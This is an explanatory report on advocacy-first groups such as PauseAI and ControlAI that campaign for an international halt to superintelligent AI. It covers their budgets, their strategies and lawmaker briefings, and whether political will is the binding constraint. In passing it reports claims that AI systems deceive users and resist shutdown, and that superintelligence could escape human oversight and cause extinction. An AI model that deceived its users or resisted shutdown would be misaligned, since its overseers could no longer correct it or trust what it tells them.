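# Advocacy-first groups for a halt to advanced AI, such as PauseAI and ControlAI

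## The groups and what they ask for

PauseAI and ControlAI, both founded in 2023, are non-profit groups that campaign for governments to stop companies from building the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence. PauseAI is a federation of volunteer chapters that hold protests and write to politicians. ControlAI has a small professional staff that briefs legislators and runs public campaigns. A few older and newer organisations share all or part of their goal, but PauseAI and ControlAI differ in working almost entirely by persuasion. They leave to others most of the technical question of how countries could check compliance with a ban.

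A halt is a binding stop to the development of the most capable general AI systems. Some campaigners want a pause, which would end once set conditions are met. Others want a legal prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks.

### Why stop, and why everywhere

People who want a halt expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone has learned to make it safe. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI warns that such a system could arrive before 2030 and that nobody has a method to contain or control it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that now also campaigns, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads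 alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that his personal estimate was above 10%. The protest group Irreplaceable reprints his remark on the page for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Campaigners consider either figure far too high to accept. In a 2026 funding appeal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), ControlAI adds that some researchers believe a developer could build superintelligence safely, but their ideas of how are varied and complicated, and none has broad support. It says most of them can still accept that superintelligence won't kill anyone if it is never built.

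These groups argue that the halt has to be international because a country that stopped alone would give up the advantages of AI development and remain exposed to the danger. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* concedes that politicians who understood the risk might still refuse to slow their own industry, since they expect economic and strategic power from leading the race. ControlAI believes that a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in all of them, in which case a national ban would provide little safety by itself. PauseAI hopes that a few countries will open treaty talks at a summit and that the rest will join later, as happened with blinding laser weapons and with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In September 2026 its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, used *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* to call on Donald Trump to start negotiating a pause treaty with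 Xi Jinping and on Andy Burnham to announce that Britain would convene a summit. ControlAI also wants the great powers to join, but it would settle for a coalition strong enough to deter China or any other country that stayed out.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A country that halts gives up economic and military advantages, so it will want to know that its rivals have not carried on in secret. Inspectors would have to find out whether anyone in the world was training a system more capable than the treaty allowed. Training at the frontier takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so much of the work would be finding those chips and determining how they are being used. Determining their use is harder than finding them, because the same chips also run finished models for ordinary users, which a treaty might well permit. Inspectors would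 also need some way to judge a system before it is finished, since proof that a superintelligence exists would come too late. In a report on ControlAI's results, its leader Andrea Miotti (2026) lists inspection regimes, sanctions and multilateral monitoring in a single sentence, and points to their use against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### What "advocacy-first" means

An advocacy-first group wants a halt to advanced AI and spends most of its staff time and money on persuasion rather than on technical or treaty research. This persuasion includes briefings, protests, advertising, press work and training volunteers to do the same.

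*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal to donors by PauseAI leaders Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, sets out three budgets. With $300,000 a year, PauseAI could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million, it would hire an operations director, two regional organisers, a fundraiser and a policy director, and open chapters in Asia. With $3.5 million, it would have five regional organisers, public affairs staff in places such as the UK and the EU, a content team and its first paid advertising. The policy director's job is the closest to a research post in any of the three budgets, and half of it is running grassroots lobbying campaigns. The foundation's list of activities does include PauseAI's research on policy measures, alongside protests, social events, grants and courses for volunteers. *Reflections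 on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of one of the conferences, mentions sign-making, lobbying training, meetings and a protest.

ControlAI's plan for $50 million a year is also heavily weighted toward advocacy. About $16 million, nearly a third, would go on advertising space. The group would hire about 18 people to brief members of the US Congress, about six to brief state legislatures and about six to run the advertisements. It would also pay for policy researchers, whose drafts would go to the legislators it briefs. Both groups wrote their plans for donors and have not had the chance to carry them out, so the plans don't show actual spending. But nothing in them suggests that either group would become a research institute if it grew.

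### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Volunteers set up groups in their own countries, and some of these groups grew into national chapters. PauseAI became a registered foundation in February 2024. Around twenty people shared the leadership, with a different subset at each meeting, until the leadership changed in December 2025. Fournes, a former deep-learning engineer, now runs PauseAI with a small paid team. He had worked unpaid for the cause for two years, mostly building the French chapter. Meindertsma sits on the board.

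PauseAI calls itself a federation of more than 15 national groups. Each chapter adopts a common charter, mission and code of conduct, uses the name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke, and otherwise makes its own decisions. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, while those in other countries still depend on one or two volunteers who may move away or get busy. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, an awkward gap for a group whose demand depends on China, and da Rui and Fournes want money partly to fill it.

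Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, or less than $200,000 in an average year. Joseph Miller writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the chapter's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. The global body had paid all of this but could continue only until the end of June 2026, and Miller had no money in hand for the months after that. Under the new structure, national chapters become separate legal entities and raise their own funds.

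In the same appeal, da Rui and Fournes warned that the global body's own money would run out in October 2026. Fournes later told a reader that a significant donation should fund PauseAI for two more months, to about December, and that if the money did run out, it would go back to being a volunteer organisation. In September Fournes was still recruiting and said PauseAI was short of people to do the work. PauseAI does not appear to have announced what happened to its finances after October.

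PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach, and the $600,000 does not include it. On its fundraising page, it describes itself as a small team that builds a grassroots movement to make public demand for a slowdown visible, and lobbies through meetings with lawmakers and pressure from constituents. It also pursues legal strategies to slow AI. Judged by how its staff spend their time, it is as clearly advocacy-first as PauseAI.

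### ControlAI

ControlAI started in October 2023. In its first months it ran three successive campaigns, one of them against deepfakes, and since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. In 2025 it had fewer than 15 staff. In March 2026 it had one employee in Canada and one in Germany, and its work with the US Congress had depended on one person for most of the previous five months. It now says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany. In Britain, ControlAI is a non-profit but not a registered charity. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for groups that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction.

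ControlAI's spending is harder to establish. Fournes has put its operating budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's, which would mean a few million dollars a year. ControlAI is seeking far more than that from large donors, and has no means of accepting gifts below $100,000 from individuals. Its entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), the German parliament's public list of lobbyists, gives a Washington address and lists only one large donor. That donor, an organisation called Secure Future Research, made an unconditional gift of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025. This would not pay even six staff, so most of ControlAI's money must reach it some other way.

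### A pause or a prohibition

PauseAI wants to halt frontier AI development worldwide "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Da Rui and Fournes say the pause should apply to advanced general-purpose AI, and they want a binding treaty to maintain it. They call the pause an instrument and would support a better one if it emerged, but they think a movement needs one clear demand.

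PauseAI also proposes a route that needs no treaty, which is to lobby three companies in the chip supply chain and the governments with leverage over them. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. This seems overstated, because a stoppage at ASML or TSMC would cut off new chips, but developers could go on training models with the chips already in data centres.

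ControlAI asks governments to ban superintelligence outright, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged them not to wait for another warning shot. The proposed ban has no stated end. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so its definition is important. ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as "AI that is more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A British legislator who supports its campaign has instead written "systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" into an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Both definitions describe what a finished system could do, but a law meant to prevent such a system would have to stop developers before they finished it. The earlier it stopped them, the more the ban would resemble a pause. ControlAI partly accepts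 this, writing in its appeal that a ban would at a minimum mean significantly slowing down improvements in general-purpose AI.

ControlAI sometimes makes much milder requests of individual legislators. The statement it invites British lawmakers to support warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban.

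The groups disagree more sharply about which worries to appeal to. One of PauseAI's 2026 campaigns, with the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job", used fear of unemployment to open a conversation about extinction. ControlAI considers it a failure when its staff spend time on job losses or AI ethics. It believes that people who merely dislike AI will settle for half-measures, and that only those who understand the risk of extinction will hold out for a ban. The two groups still cooperate. PauseAI's British chapter and ControlAI planned a joint party in London in September 2025 to launch a book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

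### Groups that are hard to place

ControlAI is less obviously an advocacy-first group than PauseAI, because it drafts bills, legal definitions and outlines of an international agreement, and has published a paper on how middle powers might prevent superintelligence. But the drafts mostly support its briefings. ControlAI wants to show legislators that a concrete measure is possible and give them something to argue over, and does not offer the drafts as final text. Da Rui and Fournes sort the groups differently, using a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer. They call ControlAI a "Reformer", which works inside institutions, and PauseAI a "Change Agent", which organises citizens. These labels fairly describe whom each group talks to, though both groups still spend most of their effort on advocacy.

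Without a breakdown of staff time, MIRI is best treated as a mixed organisation rather than an advocacy-first one. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for the general public, and MIRI's Malo Bourgon has testified to Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk, but MIRI also researches how a treaty would work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn, lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,392,000 was a pledge to match gifts from other donors. All of it was for general support, which MIRI could spend on publicity or on treaty drafts, so the funding does not show whether advocacy comes first. Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI is on the published list, which leaves out some of the round's grants.

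It is unclear whether Irreplaceable shares the goal of a halt. It called a national walkout in the United States for 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with 18 partner organisations, among them the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Women's March. All its visible work is persuasion. But its complaints include extinction, stolen creative work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance, and someone who walks out over a data centre next door may not want what PauseAI wants. Irreplaceable links to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines both demands, a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. Stop the AI Race, a newer group that organises rallies, is one of the 18 partners and belongs with PauseAI, judging by its activities.

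WeMove Europe, which runs petitions on many subjects, falls outside the definition. In its August 2026 petition to the EU, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, it asks for a temporary pause, stronger data protection, legal liability for AI companies and AI development for the common good. Its pause would last until countries had drafted a global treaty, whereas PauseAI wants a treaty to make the pause binding.

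## What it means to call political will the binding constraint

PauseAI and ControlAI spend their money on persuasion because they believe a halt mainly lacks political will. Charbel Segerie's 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes that claim in its title. Segerie argues that good safety practices already exist but nobody applies or enforces them, though Segerie does not call for research to stop.

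A binding constraint is the missing condition whose easing would do most to bring a goal closer. To show that political will is the binding constraint on a halt, campaigners need to show that a dollar spent on building political will does more to bring a halt closer than a dollar spent on anything else, including the design of inspections. Showing that political will is scarce, which hardly anyone disputes, is not enough.

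### What political will is

People who study politics have long complained about the phrase "political will". Linn Hammergren wrote in 1998 that it is "never defined except by its absence", and the UK government's *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will* repeats the remark as a warning to people who run aid programmes. Blaming inaction on a lack of will is circular if the inaction is the only evidence that will was lacking.

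In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) avoid circularity by defining political will as "the extent of committed support among key decision makers" for a particular solution to a particular problem. In their longer version, political will exists when enough decision makers share an understanding of a problem on the formal agenda and are committed to supporting a solution that they all recognise and that could work.

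"Enough" means enough to pass the policy and carry it out without a veto. Their example is US health-care reform in 2009 and 2010, which needed the president, a majority of the House and 60 of 100 senators, until the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote in a Massachusetts special election and had to find another procedure. A formal US treaty to halt AI would need the president and two thirds of the Senate, and China's leaders would have to agree separately. Legislators in London or Berlin belong to neither group, so their support contributes to a worldwide halt only if it eventually persuades someone in one of those groups, or if their own governments join.

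Commitment is harder to observe than numbers, so Post and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs. One is a public statement that a politician would be embarrassed to reverse. Others are whether the government has assigned analysts and money to the policy, or included penalties that would hurt. They also list ways of faking commitment, such as passing a law without funding it or studying an issue "to death". By these tests, a government with political will for a halt would be paying people to negotiate one.

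*Understanding 'Political Will'* instead defines the term as the determination of an individual politician. Segerie's essay also starts from a single policymaker. Political will is easier to count under this definition, since each politician who is persuaded adds to the total, but a hundred determined backbenchers may still be unable to enact anything. Post and colleagues therefore treat political will as a property of the group.

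Post and colleagues' definition of political will requires a solution that could work, and a halt that nobody could verify might not work. Will would then partly consist of verification, so it would make little sense to ask which of the two is scarcer. Post and colleagues accept that one could drop this requirement and keep most of the definition, and comparing will with verification requires dropping it. Political will then means committed support for a halt among the decision makers who could enact it, strong enough that they accept its drawbacks.

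### Knowing, having a reason, and accepting the cost

In everyday use, "political will" also covers knowing about a problem and having a political reason to act on it, both of which usually come before commitment. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who receives an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. She has no political reason to act, because her voters don't write to her about AI, her government is courting the industry for investment, and her colleagues would rather wait. PauseAI met a real case at its Brussels conference in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

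Now suppose that nobody has briefed her, but hundreds of voters have written that they fear for their jobs and want AI stopped. With an election coming, she has a good reason to support a pause even if she knows nothing about the risk of extinction. But she might be just as happy to offer them a retraining fund instead.

Or suppose she has had both the briefing and the letters. She signs a statement about the dangers of superintelligence, which carries little political risk. Then a bill comes up that would cancel a large investment in her region, and her party leaders tell her to oppose it. If she abstains, she has the knowledge and a reason to act but does not accept the political risk.

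She could also be willing to accept the consequences of voting for a halt but lack the rest. If she were about to retire, with no AI company in her region and no interest in another job, lobbyists and party leaders could do little to her. But she would have no reason to vote for a halt if nobody had told her about the risk or asked for her vote.

In the strict sense, political will means only the willingness to accept what a country would lose by halting. The distinction affects what campaigners should do, because a briefing can supply knowledge and organised voters can supply a reason to act, but neither necessarily changes the loss. Voters can protect a politician's seat, but they can't restore the economic and military advantages her country would give up. The size of that loss depends partly on whether rivals stop too.

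The groups could all call political will the bottleneck and mean different things by it, because they disagree about which of these is missing. PauseAI says on its website that the core problem in politics is a lack of information and of "emotional internalization", and that public support already exists. Da Rui and Fournes attribute the gap to politicians' incentives. ControlAI concentrates on lawmakers who have never heard of the risk.

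### PauseAI's five conditions

Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions that they think an international pause requires.

| Condition | What it would take | Who they expect to supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public mandate | Visible enough support that leaders gain by signing | PauseAI |
| Elite consensus | Enough influential people who think pausing is the responsible position | Mostly experts and policy organisations |
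| Will in several major powers | Enough that refusing to cooperate becomes unattractive | PauseAI |
| Technical and governance framework | Rules and checks ready to put into effect | Mostly experts and policy organisations |
| Capacity to use a triggering event | An organisation able to turn a sudden crisis into political action | PauseAI |

Verification is part of the framework. Knowledge of the risk is a large part of elite consensus, and a public mandate gives politicians a reason to act. So three of the five conditions concern political will in the loose sense of the phrase.

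PauseAI claims to supply three conditions, and its claim is least convincing for political will in the major powers. It has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate body. Da Rui and Fournes answer that countries outside the race can press for talks and one of them could convene a summit. A reader of their appeal guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to be agreed if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, but admitted having no evidence for the figure. Another replied that a proposal from a non-aligned country would look less like surrender to either Washington or Beijing. That might help diplomatically, but someone would still have to persuade the American and Chinese governments.

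### The argument, premise by premise

The case for putting persuasion first, pieced together from the groups' writings, has four premises: a halt requires all of the conditions, political will is the furthest from being met, money can increase it, and others are already handling the rest. The conclusion is that donors and volunteers should put their next dollar or hour into building political will.

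If a major power accepted a binding limit on AI while one of the conditions was missing, that would count against the claim that all are necessary. One reader of the PauseAI appeal cited a 2026 case in which the US administration banned Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, without any visible public constituency asking for it. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never move without one. He defended the narrower claim that they won't adopt a durable, international pause without one, because it would constrain a powerful industry and governments' own hopes of supremacy. He added that another president can undo an overnight decision just as quickly. His reply seems right as far as it goes, since banning one model is a much smaller act than a halt.

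But da Rui and Fournes also concede that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They think an AI moratorium needs one because the incentives to continue are much greater. A public mandate then looks more like a powerful, perhaps decisive, aid to political will than a separate requirement.

People also disagree about whether a pause needs a ready framework. One commenter on the 2026 essay *AI pause the case for ASAP* argued that Washington could get about 80% of the way to a pause by telling the big American labs to stop and working out the details later. Another thought the infrastructure had to come first. The first accepted that a lasting arrangement with China would need monitoring and take longer, so the two disagree mainly about a national stop.

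Some people who work on the technical side support the claim that political will is the condition furthest from being met. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted a treaty that they believe would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it today, but they say the political will for it does not yet exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make their design less effective, so the technical condition could become harder to meet while campaigners work on the political one.

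Some legislators have shown signs of political will. The Sanders bill would also direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Neither bill has nearly enough decision makers behind it.

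Political will may be rising quickly, though. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, notes that 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres in November went against the industry. Texas voters also replaced Greg Abbott, their Republican governor, with a Democrat who had campaigned for a moratorium on building data centres. Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI, reads this as support for a pause in development itself and cites polls that favour one. The ballot measures don't show support for a pause, since someone can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use. Raile, Raile and colleagues (2014), in *Defining Public Will*, caution against treating majority opinion as public will, which also requires a shared view of the remedy and the resolve to keep acting. Still, a governor's defeat gives other politicians a reason to take the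 subject seriously. If several governments committed to a halt and the talks then failed over inspections, will would no longer be the binding constraint.

The groups' best evidence on whether money can change political will comes from Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* found that about three full-time advisers, starting with no contacts, obtained 125 signatures from lawmakers in sixteen months, or roughly one for every twelve days of an adviser's time. This shows that money can get lawmakers to sign, but signing is a much smaller commitment than accepting the sacrifices a halt would require.

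A more awkward possibility is that events raise concern about AI more than campaigning does. *One year of PauseAI UK* predicts that AI progress itself will be the main driver of the chapter's growth, and describes the chapter's role as making the best use of existing concern. In September 2026 Fournes said that a week of news following a resignation had opened the political debate as wide as it was likely to get. If concern rises just as fast in countries where no group is campaigning, then money is not what raises it. Money might still pay for the organisation needed to turn a crisis into policy, but that benefit is narrower, and harder to measure because it would show only when a crisis came.

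Other people are working on the technical conditions. PauseAI's British chapter generally defers to organisations such as MIRI for treaty texts and the details of enforcement. Krueger and 26 colleagues have proposed a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would stop making chips that can train AI and switch to chips that can only run approved models. They estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. But the proposal is not yet a framework that governments could put into effect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, reports that researchers have yet to examine many questions of implementation in any detail. If the technical work is moving too slowly to be ready when governments want it, political will is not the binding constraint, even though others are doing that work.

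### A worked illustration

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the necessary governments will come to want a halt enough to accept its costs. If they do, suppose there is a 40% chance that they will have adequate verification in time. The chance of a halt is the product of the two:

0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%.

Raising will by one percentage point, from 0.05 to 0.06, gives 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. Raising verification by the same amount, from 0.4 to 0.41, gives 0.05 × 0.41 = 0.0205, a gain of 0.05 points. The gain from will is eight times as large because the gain from raising either factor is the size of the step multiplied by the other factor, and 0.4 is eight times 0.05. If five conditions were multiplied together, the same step would still raise the product most when applied to the lowest one.

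This is the arithmetic behind the case for persuasion first, but it assumes that the two steps cost the same. Suppose instead that a one-point step in verification costs $1 million, so that each million spent there adds 0.05 points to the chance of a halt. The value of spending on will then depends on the price of a step in will:

| Cost of a one-point step in will | Gain per $1 million spent on will | Better use of the money |
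| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 0.4 points | Will, by eight times |
| $4 million | 0.1 points | Will, by two times |
| $8 million | 0.05 points | Equal |
| $20 million | 0.02 points | Verification, by two and a half times |

Political will remains the better thing to fund only if raising it by one point costs less than eight times as much as raising verification by one point, and nobody has measured either cost. A one-point increase raises will by a fifth but verification by only a fortieth. If a million dollars would raise either factor by a tenth of its current value, the product would be the same either way, since 0.055 × 0.4 and 0.05 × 0.44 both equal 0.022.

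The advantage of raising political will over improving verification also shrinks as campaigners succeed. If the chance of sufficient will rose to 20% and the chance of adequate verification stayed at 40%, the ratio would fall from eight to two. People who are optimistic about political will should therefore be less sure of the argument than pessimists. An Australian PauseAI volunteer wrote that his gut feeling at the start was about a 15% chance of a pause treaty, and that recent events had raised it. Even his original figure, combined with a 40% chance of adequate verification, would imply a 37.5% chance of sufficient will, and increasing that chance would help hardly more than an equal increase in the chance of adequate verification.

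Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, which they probably aren't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that many ideal verification tools aren't yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Governments that wanted a halt badly enough would grant more access, so more political will could improve verification. Better verification could also increase political will, if governments won't commit to a halt they can't check.

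The word "bottleneck" suggests a different model, in which only the scarcest condition counts. If one machine on a production line handles five items an hour and the next handles forty, the line produces five, and speeding up the faster machine achieves nothing. If a halt worked like this, money spent on verification would be wasted until political will caught up, and the relative costs in the table would be irrelevant. When the factors multiply, better verification always adds something, and at a low enough price it is a better purchase than more political will.

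Da Rui and Fournes expect a sudden crisis to open a brief window for a treaty, which they say will be within reach only if others have done the technical preparation in parallel. On their account, work on verification has to progress while political will is still scarce. The strict model would fit if governments could commit first and build verification afterwards, without time pressure.

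## Briefing lawmakers who have not heard of the risk

In ControlAI's experience, most legislators have never heard anyone explain plainly that AI could kill everybody, and one honest conversation is often enough to win their support. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, the version of the funding appeal on ControlAI's site, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call basic awareness the primary bottleneck to an international ban.

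Miotti and colleagues blame the experts for lawmakers' ignorance of the risk. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies and many scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI has met had never heard of it. A single signature doesn't impress politicians much, since they expect people who fear that everyone will die to keep saying so. Miotti and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, Altman did not correct the senator and went on to talk about employment.

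In their view, awareness would lead to a ban through the ministers and officials who negotiate treaties. These people seldom take a bold position on their own, and respond to what they hear from colleagues, advisers, relatives, journalists, legislators and voters. A government can easily ignore one small faction, but a ban can become a national priority if enough of these groups ask for it. ControlAI does not support policies that do not address the risk of extinction, such as moratoriums on data centres, even though these were popular with American voters in November.

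Miotti and colleagues think raising awareness can achieve a lot because almost nobody wants to die. Campaigns over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side has to outspend the other, whereas extinction would be equally bad for rich and poor, and for China and America. They put the chance of a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, and say the figures are mostly gut feeling. But they also concede that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and paying or pressing other countries to join. People who all want to survive can still disagree about how likely extinction is and how much to give up to avoid it, and companies that expect to profit from AI have a strong incentive to encourage that disagreement.

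### The Direct Institutional Plan

*The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out ControlAI's method in two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform "every relevant person in the democratic process" and convince each of them to take a stance on those policies. This group includes lawmakers, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups. ControlAI calls the plan obvious and considers it a failure of civic life that nobody had seriously tried it.

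Four policies come first, all of which a country could adopt by itself:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
- a ban on dangerous capabilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking
- a duty on companies to show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities
- a licensing system for advanced AI development

The third rule could be the strictest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in an endorsement on ControlAI's home page, says developers can't currently comply with any effective regulation because they don't understand what they are building. If he is right, a company could not show what the rule requires, and the rule would stop its most advanced work even though it doesn't mention superintelligence.

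ControlAI expects countries that adopt such laws to build pressure for a treaty. Anyone may carry out the plan in their own country without joining ControlAI or asking its permission.

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* explains why the group chose this plan over others. Groups such as METR test AI models for dangerous behaviour and report what they find, but nothing obliges a company to stop when it gets a bad result. Open Philanthropy, a large donor, helped to place people it trusted in AI companies and governments. ControlAI objects that this leaves the public out and makes allies compete for a limited number of influential posts. Briefing lawmakers avoids that competition because there is always another legislator to brief. These descriptions of METR and Open Philanthropy come from a rival, though the point about numbers seems fair.

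ControlAI's main criticism of other plans is that they leave the hardest part of the problem to someone else. Its own plan ends with an international agreement that enforces the ban, but the plan is open to a similar criticism because it doesn't explain how anyone would check compliance.

### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI piloted its briefings in Britain, where it began with no contacts in Parliament and wrote to as many members as it could, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez, who leads this work, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. A parliamentarian attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff alone. Of the 140 briefings, 42%, or about 59, were for members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats. Another 35% were for members of the House of Lords,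 and 22% were for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who do not vote on laws at Westminster.

In a briefing, ControlAI explains what superintelligence is, why it might cause extinction and how an international agreement could prevent it. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. Party affiliation made less difference than García Martínez had expected. Having a background in computing or a child who worked in the industry mattered more.

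At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the legislator to support its campaign statement publicly. About half of those briefed have signed, although staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters took the greatest risk of looking foolish. Growth was then steady up to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less work. Growth seems to have slowed since. ControlAI had about 125 British signatures by the spring of 2026, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as "more than 125" at the end of July. ControlAI may have run short of legislators who are easy to persuade, or its staff may have moved on to harder tasks.

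ControlAI tries to get legislators to speak about the risk in their own words. It counts speeches, articles and major interviews in which a lawmaker it has already briefed mentions extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. In April 2026 the British count was 21, compared with about 120 signatures on the statement. The count includes any briefed lawmaker who would have spoken without the briefing.

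ControlAI models all this on a sales funnel, in which staff try to raise the share of people who move from each stage to the next. Miotti and colleagues say that even a new graduate could do the work. Their best evidence is Canada, where Samuel Buteau, an employee with no experience in policy, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. But few new graduates could answer a senator's questions as well as Buteau, who, according to ControlAI's page on Canada, had more than ten years of experience in AI research and had worked on safety with Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists.

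The last stage is parliamentary action. In Britain, the House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. ControlAI advised on an amendment, supported by more than ten MPs, that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. In Canada, its work led to a series of committee hearings. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, told one committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, according to a parliamentary transcript.

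ControlAI asks more of Canadian legislators than of British ones. Its Canadian statement calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists signatories including several Conservative MPs, several senators, and Martin Champoux on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. A legislator can therefore learn of the risk from ControlAI and then sign a statement endorsing a ban.

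ControlAI involves citizens at every stage. Its website has a tool for writing to representatives, which about 30,000 people had used by April 2026 to send more than 200,000 messages, most of them to American lawmakers. Even if all 30,000 people lived in the United States and were spread evenly, each of the 435 House districts would have only about 70. García Martínez nevertheless credits constituents' emails with making the subject more pressing for British MPs. ControlAI has also started local chapters, and Amadori says volunteer groups in the United States will meet and brief their own representatives.

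### Reach by country

In March 2026 Andrea Miotti said ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers, plus more than 90 US congressional offices. In two months, its single staff member in each of Canada and Germany had raised the number of lawmakers briefed there from about 50 to more than 100. By June the number of lawmakers briefed across all four countries had passed 300. The country figures come from different dates.

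| Country | Briefed | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | More than 150 parliamentarians, and the Prime Minister's office | From November 2024 |
| Canada | More than 120 MPs and senators, 34 of them in February 2026 | Just over nine months |
| United States | 18 members of Congress in person, and more than 90 congressional offices | About five months to April 2026 |
| Germany | No separate total; more than 100 together with Canada | To March 2026 |

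The American row is the weakest, though the United States matters most for a halt. ControlAI has met 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the total, and most of its other meetings there were with staff. It thinks that with $50 million a year, its 18 advocates would have time to meet every member within three to six months, though it says they might often get a staffer instead. PauseAI's German chapter also gives briefings and has reached more than 40 members of the Bundestag, according to da Rui and Fournes.

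### Does information change what officials do?

The best evidence that briefing politicians can influence policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities to test whether mayors act on research when told about it. The research was on reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier trials had shown to increase the share who pay.

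The experiment took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on the letters and left the other 937 as a control group. About 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town was sending reminders. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, or about a third. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who didn't attend, the average increase across all invited mayors was about 4 points.

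Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment on how 764 officials' beliefs responded to research on a much more expensive policy, early childhood programmes. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the result of a study. Most then moved their own estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. Officials who came to think better of the programmes were also willing to pay more for advice on running one. But the researchers did not measure whether any town then started a programme.

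ControlAI can take some encouragement from this. Officials sometimes fail to do a useful thing only because nobody has told them about it. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who faced another election, so politicians don't always need a reward from voters to act.

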